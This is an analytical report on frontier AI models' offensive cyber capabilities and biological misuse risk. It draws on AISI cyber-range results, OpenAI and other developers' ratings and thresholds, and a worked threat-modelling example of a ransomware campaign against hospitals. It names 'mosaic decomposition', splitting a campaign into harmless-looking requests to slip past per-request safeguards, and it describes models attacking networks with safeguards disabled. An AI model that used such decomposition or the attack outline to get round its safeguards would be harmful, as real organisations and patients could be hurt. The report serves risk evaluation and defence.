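| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High, for lack of consistency |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| August 2026 | Astra, before release | Critical not ruled out |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, the first model at this level |

The line begins with coding models and ends with a general-purpose one, which fits the earlier finding that the "coding" label is a poor guide to danger. In August, OpenAI applied its February reasoning one level higher. After a few days of internal tests showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity, OpenAI concluded from the results and expert assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level. It published that conclusion the next day.

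Irregular measured the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, partly with FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium and from 17% to 39% on Hard. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy, so challenges that are harder for people are not always harder for a model. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

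OpenAI again assigned a level while the hardest outside test remained unsolved, as it did in February when the CyScenarioBench score was zero. GPT-6 Astra solved no Elite challenge, so Irregular's tests do not show that it reaches Critical by the first route, which requires zero-days across many hardened systems. The best public evidence on the second route, which requires devising a new kind of attack from only a general aim, comes from AISI.

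### How long a task can a model complete?

OpenAI chooses its own tests and has changed them between releases, whereas AISI tests models from several companies on the same tasks. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025. It also reports that a model first completed an expert-level task, which can require ten years of experience, in 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in 2026 OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert-level tasks in AISI's advanced suite, ahead of Mythos Preview at 68.6% and GPT-5.4 at 52.4%.

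A percentage like this depends on which tasks the testers include. AISI therefore also estimates a *time horizon*, the length of task (in human expert time) that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, uses a reliability of 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI would expect it to succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert that long, provided they resemble the test tasks. To keep results comparable over the years, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

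In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which is nearly threefold growth a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

AISI calculates a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on ordinary software tasks. This similarity is consistent with programming and attacking depending on the same skills, although general improvements in the models could also explain it.

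These numbers are less exact than they look. AISI timed human experts on only a little more than a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the suite is too easy to show the model's limit. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The token limit also keeps the estimates low, because recent models benefit most from a larger budget. The direction of the trend is much more certain than the exact rate. The pre-Mythos Preview doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

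### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Most of AISI's tasks involve a single weakness in a self-contained set-up. To test whether a model can link many steps, AISI uses ranges, which it describes as expert-built networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities that form an attack chain. In its earlier ranges, the model started with access to the network and faced no active defenders, defensive tools or penalty for setting off alerts.

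The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The model did not complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, though AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking such systems. A newer version of Mythos Preview soon solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. AISI notes that capability can therefore jump without the release of a new model. This also means that a developer's test of an early version may understate what the final version can do.

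AISI has also compared these models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. In July 2026, it reported that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Neither model came close to the leaders on The Last Ones, where GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result.

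GPT-5.6 Sol then failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has separately administered corporate, management and research areas, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that automatically protects individual machines. The models started on an attacker's machine connected to the network, but had no login details. AISI told them only to gain control of the research area. Unlike in the earlier ranges, AISI had not planted a route for them to find.

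GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in eleven, and an unrelated technical fault cut short its twelfth. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI spent five months building the range and had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

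AISI counted every run on Zero Energy, so the results are evidence of consistency, which OpenAI's range could not provide. A model with an 80% chance of success would get through twelve runs without a failure only about 7% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's real success rate on this network is probably above 80%. But all twelve runs took place on the same network, where a router misconfigured by mistake let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside. AISI describes this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The result therefore shows reliable movement through a network from the inside, but is much weaker evidence of the ability to break in. AISI plans to test starting from inside and starting from outside separately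 in the next version.

How the models worked may matter more than how often they succeeded. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. According to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026), the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical. The results fit the second route to Critical in particular, because the models had only an aim and had to work out the attack themselves. The support is partial because a simulated company without human defenders is still some way from a hardened military or industrial system.

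AISI ran all the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, as is usual when measuring capability. Someone using the public version would face refusals and monitoring. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test network also had no defenders. Help Net Security lists further simplifications: AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, the software lacked the latest patches, and the network had no cloud services, real users or old equipment. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according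 to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The absence of defenders in the test is a smaller caveat for a company that has no one watching its network at night than for a bank with a permanent security team.

In other respects, the test may understate the danger. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and said that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results. The test did not measure how much either model would help a human attacker.

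## Is cyber-offence really the highest risk of a coding model?

Cyber-offence ranks first among the misuse risks of a coding model by likelihood of serious misuse and by how much dangerous capability each new model adds, but biological weapons rank first by worst possible outcome. The other candidates are chemical weapons and ordinary harmful content, such as threats, hate speech and help with petty crime. No risk ranks first on all five criteria for comparing them, which are worst-case severity, likelihood, uplift over existing tools, closeness to the product's normal use, and the capability that each new model adds.

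### Ordinary harmful content

OpenAI warned that its conversational tests for ordinary harmful content do not reflect the real-world risk of a coding-focused model. The tests are conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use, chosen because OpenAI's existing models did not yet handle them well. The score is the share of replies that stay within the company's content rules. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about as well as the general model GPT-5.2, so specialising in code had not made it noticeably more likely to break those rules in conversation.

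Harmful requests can also reach a coding agent as programming tasks, such as building a website to sell illegal drugs. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), which covers the coding model GPT-5-Codex, reports that the training behind ChatGPT's refusals already led to refusals of such tasks. Malware needed more work, so OpenAI wrote a more detailed policy for it and generated new training examples that included code and simulated working environments.

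This is a good reason to rank cyber-offence above ordinary harmful content on a coding model, but it doesn't help compare cyber-offence with biological misuse, which OpenAI tests separately. Ordinary harmful content may be the more frequent kind of misuse. The conversational tests don't measure how frequent it is, because OpenAI deliberately filled them with hard cases and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. But a single case of ordinary harmful content usually does limited harm, and a coding model probably adds little to what any chat model already offers.

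### The worst case

xAI has made the plainest argument for putting biology first. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company called the expert-level biology skills of Grok 4, a general-purpose model, its "area of highest concern". It gave priority to biological weapons because they could do harm on the greatest scale, and because leading models significantly lower the barrier to making them. On text questions about faulty virology experiments, Grok 4 scored 60% through xAI's interface for developers and 71% in the web version, compared with 22.1% for human experts. Outside testers, meanwhile, found that Grok 4 was still worse than a human professional at carrying out a complete cyberattack.

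xAI gives no casualty figures, but the argument about scale is easy to follow. A contagious pathogen keeps spreading after its release without further work by the attacker. Most cyberattacks damage data, money or services, which the owners can often restore. Some could kill, for example by shutting down a hospital, and OpenAI's Critical level exists for attacks that could be catastrophic. Even so, a pandemic could kill far more people than most cyberattacks.

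Chemical weapons rank below biological weapons because a chemical does not reproduce. OpenAI rates the two as one category, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company bases the rating on biology tests because biological threats are potentially more severe.

A given pandemic would be equally terrible whether or not the attacker had used a coding model. A model changes the risk mainly by making an attack more likely, or by enabling a worse attack than the attacker could otherwise have managed. Even a little uplift in biology deserves attention because the harm could be so severe, but the severity of the harm isn't evidence of how much uplift a particular model provides.

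### Biology reached High first

OpenAI also rated biology higher than cybersecurity at first. In September 2025, it treated GPT-5-Codex as High in biology and chemistry, almost five months before it first launched a model as High in cybersecurity.

However, OpenAI carried over GPT-5-Codex's biology rating and safeguards from GPT-5, the general model it adapted for coding, and reported no new biology tests. The extra training data emphasised a human-like coding style. The rating therefore reflects GPT-5's knowledge of biology and is not evidence that learning to code made the model more dangerous in that area.

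The thresholds also measure different things. A model is High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, whereas the High threshold in cybersecurity mainly concerns the scale of attacks. Reaching one threshold before the other therefore does not mean the first risk is larger.

An outside assessment from the same period found a similar order of risks. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) tested 18 models from several companies against "yellow lines", its early-warning levels. No model crossed the line for cyber-offence, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed it for biology and chemistry. It said a firmer conclusion would require detailed threat modelling.

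By September 2026, OpenAI had reversed its ranking of the two risks, rating GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity but only High in biology. Ranking biology first was reasonable for the models of mid-2025, but it is out of date for OpenAI's newest ones.

### What each new model adds

OpenAI thinks one of the main bottlenecks for would-be makers of biological weapons is practical laboratory skill, so it tests whether models can find and correct mistakes in experiments. For one test, scientists with doctorates wrote up 52 procedures they had used, then wrote three questions about each, describing an error and the failed result. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same as GPT-5.2-Codex on these questions and on a test of know-how that rarely appears in print. The older model scored higher on virology questions. Every model scored below the median expert's 42% on a test of errors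 in published procedures.

Over the same step, only one of OpenAI's three cyber tests, the cyber range, showed a clear gain. The contrast between flat biology skill and rising cyber skill therefore depends on a single test in this case.

GPT-6 Astra provides stronger evidence. It solved more than twice as many of Irregular's challenges on real software and hardware as GPT-5.6 Sol. In biology, OpenAI tested how well both models could predict the results of unpublished or withheld experiments, as a rough measure of the design skills a Critical rating would require. Higher scores are better, and the table gives the better result where OpenAI tested two versions of Astra.

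| Biology test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's provisional mark for Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells package their contents | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which animal proteins let bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Astra also fell short on a fourth test, which involved viruses that infect bacteria. Of the three comparisons in the table, only the protein test shows a substantial gain.

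Some of the flatness may come from the tests. OpenAI suspects that two of its four tests for the High level have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between new models, and it may retire them. Refusals also make the results harder to interpret. Astra scored 63% on the test of unpublished know-how, but it would score 90% if every refusal counted as correct, which is how OpenAI calculates a cautious upper limit.

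Astra scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol (65.9% against 66.5%) on questions about human pathogens from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. But when SecureBio asked the models to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, which is largely a programming task, a version of Astra without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better coding can therefore make a model better at computational biology, even if its knowledge of laboratory work stays the same.

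Claude Mythos 5 may be an exception to the rule that new models add more in cyber than in biology. Anthropic found it only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. In biology, the company judged that Mythos 5 could help with known weapons (a level it calls CB-1) but had not crossed the threshold for novel ones (CB-2). It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

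Anthropic has changed its definition of the CB-2 threshold, which makes the trend harder to follow. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi writes that the threshold used to cover models that give attackers significant help in general, but now covers only those that can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists. thezvi considers the new threshold strictly harder to cross. If so, two models with the same rating may differ in how much they would help an attacker, and an unchanged biology rating at Anthropic is weak evidence that its models' biology skills have not improved.

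### What novices achieved in a laboratory

Test scores can't show whether a person would succeed in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, so the comparison directly measures how much the models help beyond the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

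The tasks imitated the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), so the models made no significant difference.

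The models helped more with some tasks than others. In the group with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for this task, but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Watching someone handle cells seems to teach beginners things that written advice does not.

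However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A modest benefit is therefore more probable than none, but a very large one is unlikely for novices using these models.

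The models dated from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with DNA, and people may have become better at using them. But participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one continuous process, as a real attacker would.

The trial also tested only novices. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who otherwise couldn't make such weapons, but was less sure how much it might speed up people who already had the expertise. Mythos 5 raised a similar concern about well-resourced groups. The trial is therefore good evidence that physical work held back novices in 2025, but we can learn little from it about a trained team in 2026.

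Cyber-offence has no comparable physical stage. The argument that models provide greater uplift in cyber-offence rests mostly on that difference and on what models can do by themselves, not on trials of people using them.

### Misuse that resembles ordinary work

People who use a coding tool routinely ask it to find security flaws, but rarely ask it how to grow a virus. xAI notes that topics that help only attackers are far harder to identify in cybersecurity than in biology or chemistry. For Grok 4, it used narrow filters to block detailed help with critical steps towards biological and chemical weapons. For cyber-offence, it relied on the model's basic refusal policy because it judged that current models were still much weaker than professionals at carrying out complete attacks.

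That reasoning weakens as models improve, but cyber misuse remains hard to filter. A developer can block dangerous biology in a coding product and inconvenience few customers, whereas blocking all work on vulnerabilities would make the product worse at coding. In discussing GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI pointed out that legitimate programming deep inside an operating system can use techniques similar to those of malware. Even if a model had equally dangerous skills in both domains, more of the cyber risk than the biological risk would probably remain after the developer added safeguards.

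Misuse is also more likely when it is close to a model's normal use. Someone who wants to attack a computer system can use a coding agent without modifying it, and cyber misuse has already been documented. Someone trying to make a biological weapon can get advice and perhaps some data analysis from the agent, but still has to do the laboratory work. Biology is generally far from a coding model's normal use, although biologists who write software are a partial exception, and the SecureBio result suggests that this exception may grow.

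### How recent system cards weigh the two

OpenAI rated Astra one level higher for cyber than for biology, but not every developer uses that order. Anthropic (2026) assessed Claude Opus 4.8 for chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety framework, and reported its cyber tests under a separate heading. Biological weapons therefore have a more formal place than cyber in that assessment. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model was at CB-1 but not CB-2, and kept the biological and chemical protections from Opus 4.8.

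Anthropic released its September 2026 model in two forms. According to the company, the one for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

xAI's assessment of biology changed more than its scores did. In xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published in July, the company described the model's dual-use biology knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold", with limited practical help for someone already trained. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the virology test, between the two results for Grok 4, the model whose biology skills had worried xAI most. The scores are not strictly comparable because xAI had given Grok 4 only the text questions. Grok 4.5 is also closer to a coding model, since its training included data from the code editor Cursor and it is the default model in xAI's coding agent. As for its cyber skills, xAI considers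 them most useful to defenders, for finding and fixing flaws.

Scores from different companies are even harder to compare. xAI reports 87.0% for Grok 4.5 on open-ended questions about errors in laboratory procedures, while OpenAI reports 41% for Astra on questions from the same collection. xAI asked its model to identify the most important mistake, while OpenAI asked its model how to fix the procedure, so the gap does not show that Grok 4.5 has twice Astra's knowledge of biology.

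### Likelihood against severity

A ranking of misuse risks by expected harm depends on both severity and likelihood. If a biological attack did a thousand times as much harm as a serious cyberattack, a model would cause more expected harm through cyber-offence only if it led to more than a thousand additional serious cyberattacks for every additional biological attack. Capability tests don't measure how harmful each kind of attack would be or how many more attacks a model would lead to, so they can't establish that cyber-offence carries the highest expected harm.

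Cyber-offence is the most likely route from a coding model to serious misuse, because the model's normal tools already suit the task and an attacker needs no laboratory. The claim that new models add the most capability in cyber is also well supported for OpenAI's recent models, but less so for Anthropic's because of Mythos 5. However, biology still ranks first for severity.

A developer can act on both the likelihood and the severity of misuse. OpenAI kept its biology safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex when it added new ones for cyber-offence. The biology safeguards get in the way of few programmers, since few need help with dangerous biology. Removing them because cyber misuse is more likely would leave the more severe danger unguarded.

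## How do developers work out which attack scenarios matter most?

Developers choose among attack scenarios by threat modelling. They describe who might attack and what harm could follow, trace the steps in between, and look for the steps where a model would help most. Meta begins with the harm, Google DeepMind with records of what attackers have tried, and OpenAI with the routes that lead to severe harm. Their thresholds still centre on much the same two scenarios, in which a model either lets an unskilled person attack like an expert or carries out a whole attack by itself. Threat modelling is good at finding the stage of an attack where a model would matter, but its results depend heavily on which attackers the developer has in mind, and the published thresholds contain little about the most skilled ones.

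### From an imagined attack to a test

The Frontier Model Forum based its account of threat modelling on discussions among experts at its member companies. To see how the steps fit together, suppose a developer wants to know how much its coding agent would help someone hold hospitals to ransom.

The developer first writes down its assumptions about the attackers. In this case they are a group of five criminals who have some money and can run ordinary hacking tools, but have never found a zero-day. They want a ransom and do not care which hospitals pay it. The developer also limits the exercise, for instance by leaving out hospital employees who sell their passwords.

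Next, the developer asks what the worst outcome would be. The Forum suggests studying past disasters such as the Morris worm and NotPetya, surveying experts, or holding workshops with AI researchers and security specialists. In the hospital example, the worst outcome might be that dozens of hospitals lose access to patient records in the same week.

The developer then turns that outcome into a scenario that specifies the attacker, the flaws, the techniques, the stages and the likely damage. In this example, the group breaks into a company that supplies records software to forty hospitals, uses the supplier's connections to reach the hospitals, locks the records and demands money. To check that no step is missing, the developer compares the scenario with an established attack chain. The table uses the seven stages of the Cyber Kill Chain, which the defence company Lockheed Martin developed.

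| Stage | What the group has to do | What holds the group back |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn whom the supplier serves and what software it runs | Very little, since much of this is public |
| Weaponisation | Prepare an exploit and a program that locks records | Nobody in the group can find a new flaw |
| Delivery | Get the exploit to the supplier's systems | The supplier's filters |
| Exploitation | Use the flaw to get in | The quality of the exploit |
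| Installation | Keep a foothold in the network | Security software |
| Command and control | Direct the program from outside | Monitoring of network traffic |
| Actions on objectives | Reach forty hospitals and lock their records | Five people cannot work through forty networks before someone notices |

The group's main bottlenecks are that it lacks an exploit and has too few people for the final stage. An agent that found an exploitable flaw would make the attack possible, whereas help with reconnaissance would save the group an afternoon. The Forum advises developers to direct their safety resources at such bottlenecks. It also recommends checking the analysis against data on real attacks, such as the security firm Mandiant's yearly report on the incidents it has investigated.

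The developer now needs tests that match the bottlenecks. The Forum lists five tasks for comparing a model with other available tools: planning an attack, discovering a zero-day, developing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without help. In the hospital scenario, the tests for discovering a zero-day and gaining wider access matter most.

The test a company chooses can match the threat quite loosely. The Forum gives SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model repairs ordinary software, as an example of a test that a company might map a threat to. A high score on it would be weak evidence that five criminals could get through forty networks. A cyber range is a closer match, but most ranges have no defenders, and the chance of being noticed by a defender is a large part of what holds this group back.

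Finally, the developer keeps the threat model up to date. If a new model can find the flaw, the shortage of people becomes the main bottleneck. If incident reports show that criminal groups buy access to networks from other criminals, the lack of an exploit may never have been a bottleneck.

These steps produce scenarios, bottlenecks and tests, but no rule for deciding whether an attack on the hospitals matters more than the theft of a jet engine's design. The result also depends on which attacker the developer assumes at the start. An intelligence service may already have its own exploits and enough staff for forty networks, so its main difficulty might be staying hidden for a year. A safeguard that blocked help with finding flaws would stop the criminals in this scenario but barely hinder the intelligence service.

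### Starting from the harm

Meta's framework, which METR quoted in its December 2025 survey, names three catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and attaches a scenario to each:

- **Compromise of a well-protected company.** A model automates an entire attack on a fully patched corporate network, for example to demand a ransom or steal the company's most valuable intellectual property.
- **Mass use of zero-days.** A model finds critical flaws in popular, well-secured software and reliably exploits them before defenders can repair them. The flaws have to be ones that would take a team of human experts a month or more, on average, to find.
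- **Large-scale fraud.** A model runs long confidence tricks from start to finish, including the months of friendly conversation, the switching between platforms and the movement of the money.

In each of Meta's scenarios, the model has to do the work for much less than the black-market price. In the two hacking scenarios, speed can also count. Meta therefore measures uplift against services criminals can buy, while OpenAI measures it against the tools available in 2021. A criminal who can already hire someone reliable to break into a company gains little from a model that does it at the same price.

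Starting from outcomes may help a developer notice harms that a list of hacking skills would miss. For example, large-scale fraud depends more on patient conversation than on code, and none of the Forum's five bottleneck tasks covers it. Fraud is also further from the normal use of a coding-focused model than the other two outcomes are, so a company that sells only coding tools might reasonably rank it lower than Meta does.

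The Frontier Model Forum says that thresholds based on outcomes connect a model directly to real harm, but acknowledges that comprehensive and realistic scenarios are difficult to define and evaluate. In Meta's zero-day outcome, for example, whether a model exploits a flaw before defenders repair it depends partly on how quickly the defenders work, which no test of the model alone can measure.

Meta also reserves its critical threshold for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios. Meta says it will stop development if it cannot reduce the risk from such a model. But once several companies have models of similar ability, each could argue that its own model does not uniquely enable anything. This problem affects Meta's lower thresholds less because they depend on the amount of uplift.

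### Starting from what attackers have tried

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind based *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI is that it could make expensive stages of an attack far cheaper. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take specialists months. If a model did most of that work, many more people could afford the attack.

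To track such changes, Rodriguez and colleagues propose following the cost of a representative basket of attacks, much as economists measure inflation by following the price of a representative basket of goods. They chose attack types that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI. The paper's abstract mentions seven types, but the body describes six. The table gives one of the bottlenecks that the paper lists for each.

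| Attack type | How it works | One of its bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Tricks a person into giving access | Gathering information about the target |
| Malware | Runs hostile software on the victim's machine | Avoiding detection |
| Denial of service | Floods a service until it stops working | Generating enough traffic |
| Man-in-the-middle | Intercepts communication between two parties | Getting into position between them |
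| SQL injection | Passes commands to a database through a website's input fields | Finding a vulnerable field |
| Zero-day attack | Exploits a flaw that the maintainers do not know of | Finding the flaw |

For each stage of each attack, the researchers asked how much time, labour and specialist knowledge a human attacker needs, and how hard it is to repeat the stage against many targets. They then worked with outside organisations to build 50 challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. The challenges were new, so a model could not have seen the answers during training. Of the 50, 18 are variants of the other 32. In each challenge, the model had to find a hidden flag using at most 30 commands.

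The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small and fast model by the standards of early 2025. It solved 12 of the 50 challenges: both of the trivial ones, 6 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. Counting every attempt, it succeeded in 209 of 1,270, or 16%. The results by type of skill were uneven:

| Skill | Share of challenges solved |
|---|---|
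| Operational security (avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible) | 40% |
| Malware development | 30% |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11% |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6% |

The model often failed because of small errors, such as giving a command-line tool an option that does not exist, and long tasks leave more room for these errors. It also resorted to generic strategies or tried slight variations of a plan that had already failed. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not carry out a whole attack or help significantly with a high-impact one. They thought the AI of that time let attackers work faster and at greater volume but gave them no fundamentally new abilities.

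Their most distinctive conclusion is that evaluators pay too much attention to exploits and too little to evasion, where the model had done best. The evidence for this is thinner than the 40% suggests. The paper lists nine challenges with successful runs, and six of those are variants of just two evasion tasks, searching a large file system and encrypting one. When the model knew how the simplest detector worked, it completed the search in 50% of attempts, but without that knowledge it managed only 5%. For encryption, the success rate fell from 44% to 10%. A real intruder would often have to work without this information. Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that evasion tasks usually require fewer flawless steps in a row, so the high score may say more about the tasks than about the danger. (One of the nine is a hard challenge with a 10% success rate, which contradicts the count of no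 hard challenges solved.)

Later results reversed the order. In Irregular's February 2026 tests, GPT-5.3-Codex was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than at evasion, although the challenges were different. A developer that had used the 2025 scores to place its safeguards would have focused most on evasion, just as models were becoming good at exploits. The ranking of bottlenecks by their cost to human attackers probably remains more valid than the 2025 scores.

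Recorded attempts keep a threat model close to what attackers want, which workshops cannot guarantee. But attackers who used 2024 models would not have bothered to ask for things those models clearly could not do, so the records are likely to lack such requests. The records also contain only what Google detected. Rodriguez and colleagues try to compensate by consulting experts and including attack patterns they expect in the future.

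The tests also don't match the theory, which is about the cost of an attack. The paper proposes measuring how much faster or more cheaply an attacker could complete a stage with the model, but the published tests measured how often the model succeeded alone. An expert might still save a lot of time with a model that fails nine times out of ten, or might find that a model that succeeds costs more than their existing tools.

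### Campaigns and single actions

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI profiled possible attackers and mapped the pathways by which their operations could lead to severe harm. It then looked for "gating steps" on each pathway, which are points that an attacker has to get past and where OpenAI's technology could play a role. Gating steps are much the same as bottlenecks, but OpenAI considers a different set of attacks from Google DeepMind because it starts from severe harm and leaves out attacks that are common but minor.

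The pathways describe what OpenAI calls frontier-level cyber operations, which are sustained campaigns that combine several abilities to achieve espionage, coercion, disruption or large-scale financial or geopolitical effects. The attackers are persistent and coordinated, often build their own tools, and adapt when defenders respond. OpenAI contrasts these campaigns with conventional cyber abuse, which is episodic, opportunistic and simple, such as phishing, password harvesting, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. OpenAI's usage policies also forbid conventional abuse, but its threat model for severe harm does not centre on it.

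OpenAI found that frontier risk is best judged by whole operations or campaigns, and the hospital attack illustrates why. The criminals might ask a coding agent to list a software company's customers, explain an error in a records program, and write a script that copies a file to many machines. An administrator could make each of these requests on a normal working day. Only someone who sees them together and can tell where they lead would recognize the danger. This is why OpenAI tests complete operations and consistency as well as the ability to find exploits.

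The same finding exposes a weakness in any safeguard that checks each request separately. An attacker could divide a complex campaign into many small steps that each look harmless. OpenAI calls this "mosaic decomposition", lists it among the risks that remain after its safeguards, and describes it as under-studied. Outsiders cannot check how OpenAI reached its finding, because the public document summarises an internal report, omits details that might help attackers, and does not list the individual pathways.

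Separating campaigns from conventional abuse makes sense for deciding where the strictest safeguards go. Criminals can already send phishing emails without a frontier model, so refusing to write one prevents little severe harm. But the distinction depends on how complex an attack is, and a model can also increase harm by multiplying simple attacks. If an agent ran ten thousand opportunistic ransomware attacks in a month, the total damage might exceed that of a well-planned espionage campaign, even though each attack would be brief and unsophisticated. OpenAI's definition of High is about removing bottlenecks to scale, so it fits this case better than the description of frontier-level operations does.

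By contrast, Meta lists large-scale fraud as one of its three catastrophic outcomes, and Google DeepMind lists phishing as one of its six attack types. The companies agree more about the bottlenecks than about which simple crimes become severe when automated at scale.

### The firms' thresholds compared

A developer's threshold shows which scenarios it takes most seriously. The table summarises the threshold wording that METR recorded in December 2025 and the Frontier Model Forum recorded in January 2026.

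| Developer | What the cyber threshold describes | Attacker it names |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help with finding new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation | A moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | No fixed threshold, but a promise to investigate models that could enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks | None |
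| G42 | Automating powerful attacks that could cause critical damage | None |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Magic | Making zero-days or the breaking of critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper, among other tests | An expert, or a talented student with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta | The three outcomes described above | None |
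| Microsoft, High | Meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | A person of low to medium skill |
| Microsoft, Critical | Help with exploiting major vulnerabilities, or new strategies against hardened targets | A low-skilled person, or a well-resourced expert |
| OpenAI, High | Removing the bottlenecks to operating at scale | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-days in many hardened systems, or new kinds of attack from only a general aim | None |
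| xAI | No numerical threshold for cyber | None |

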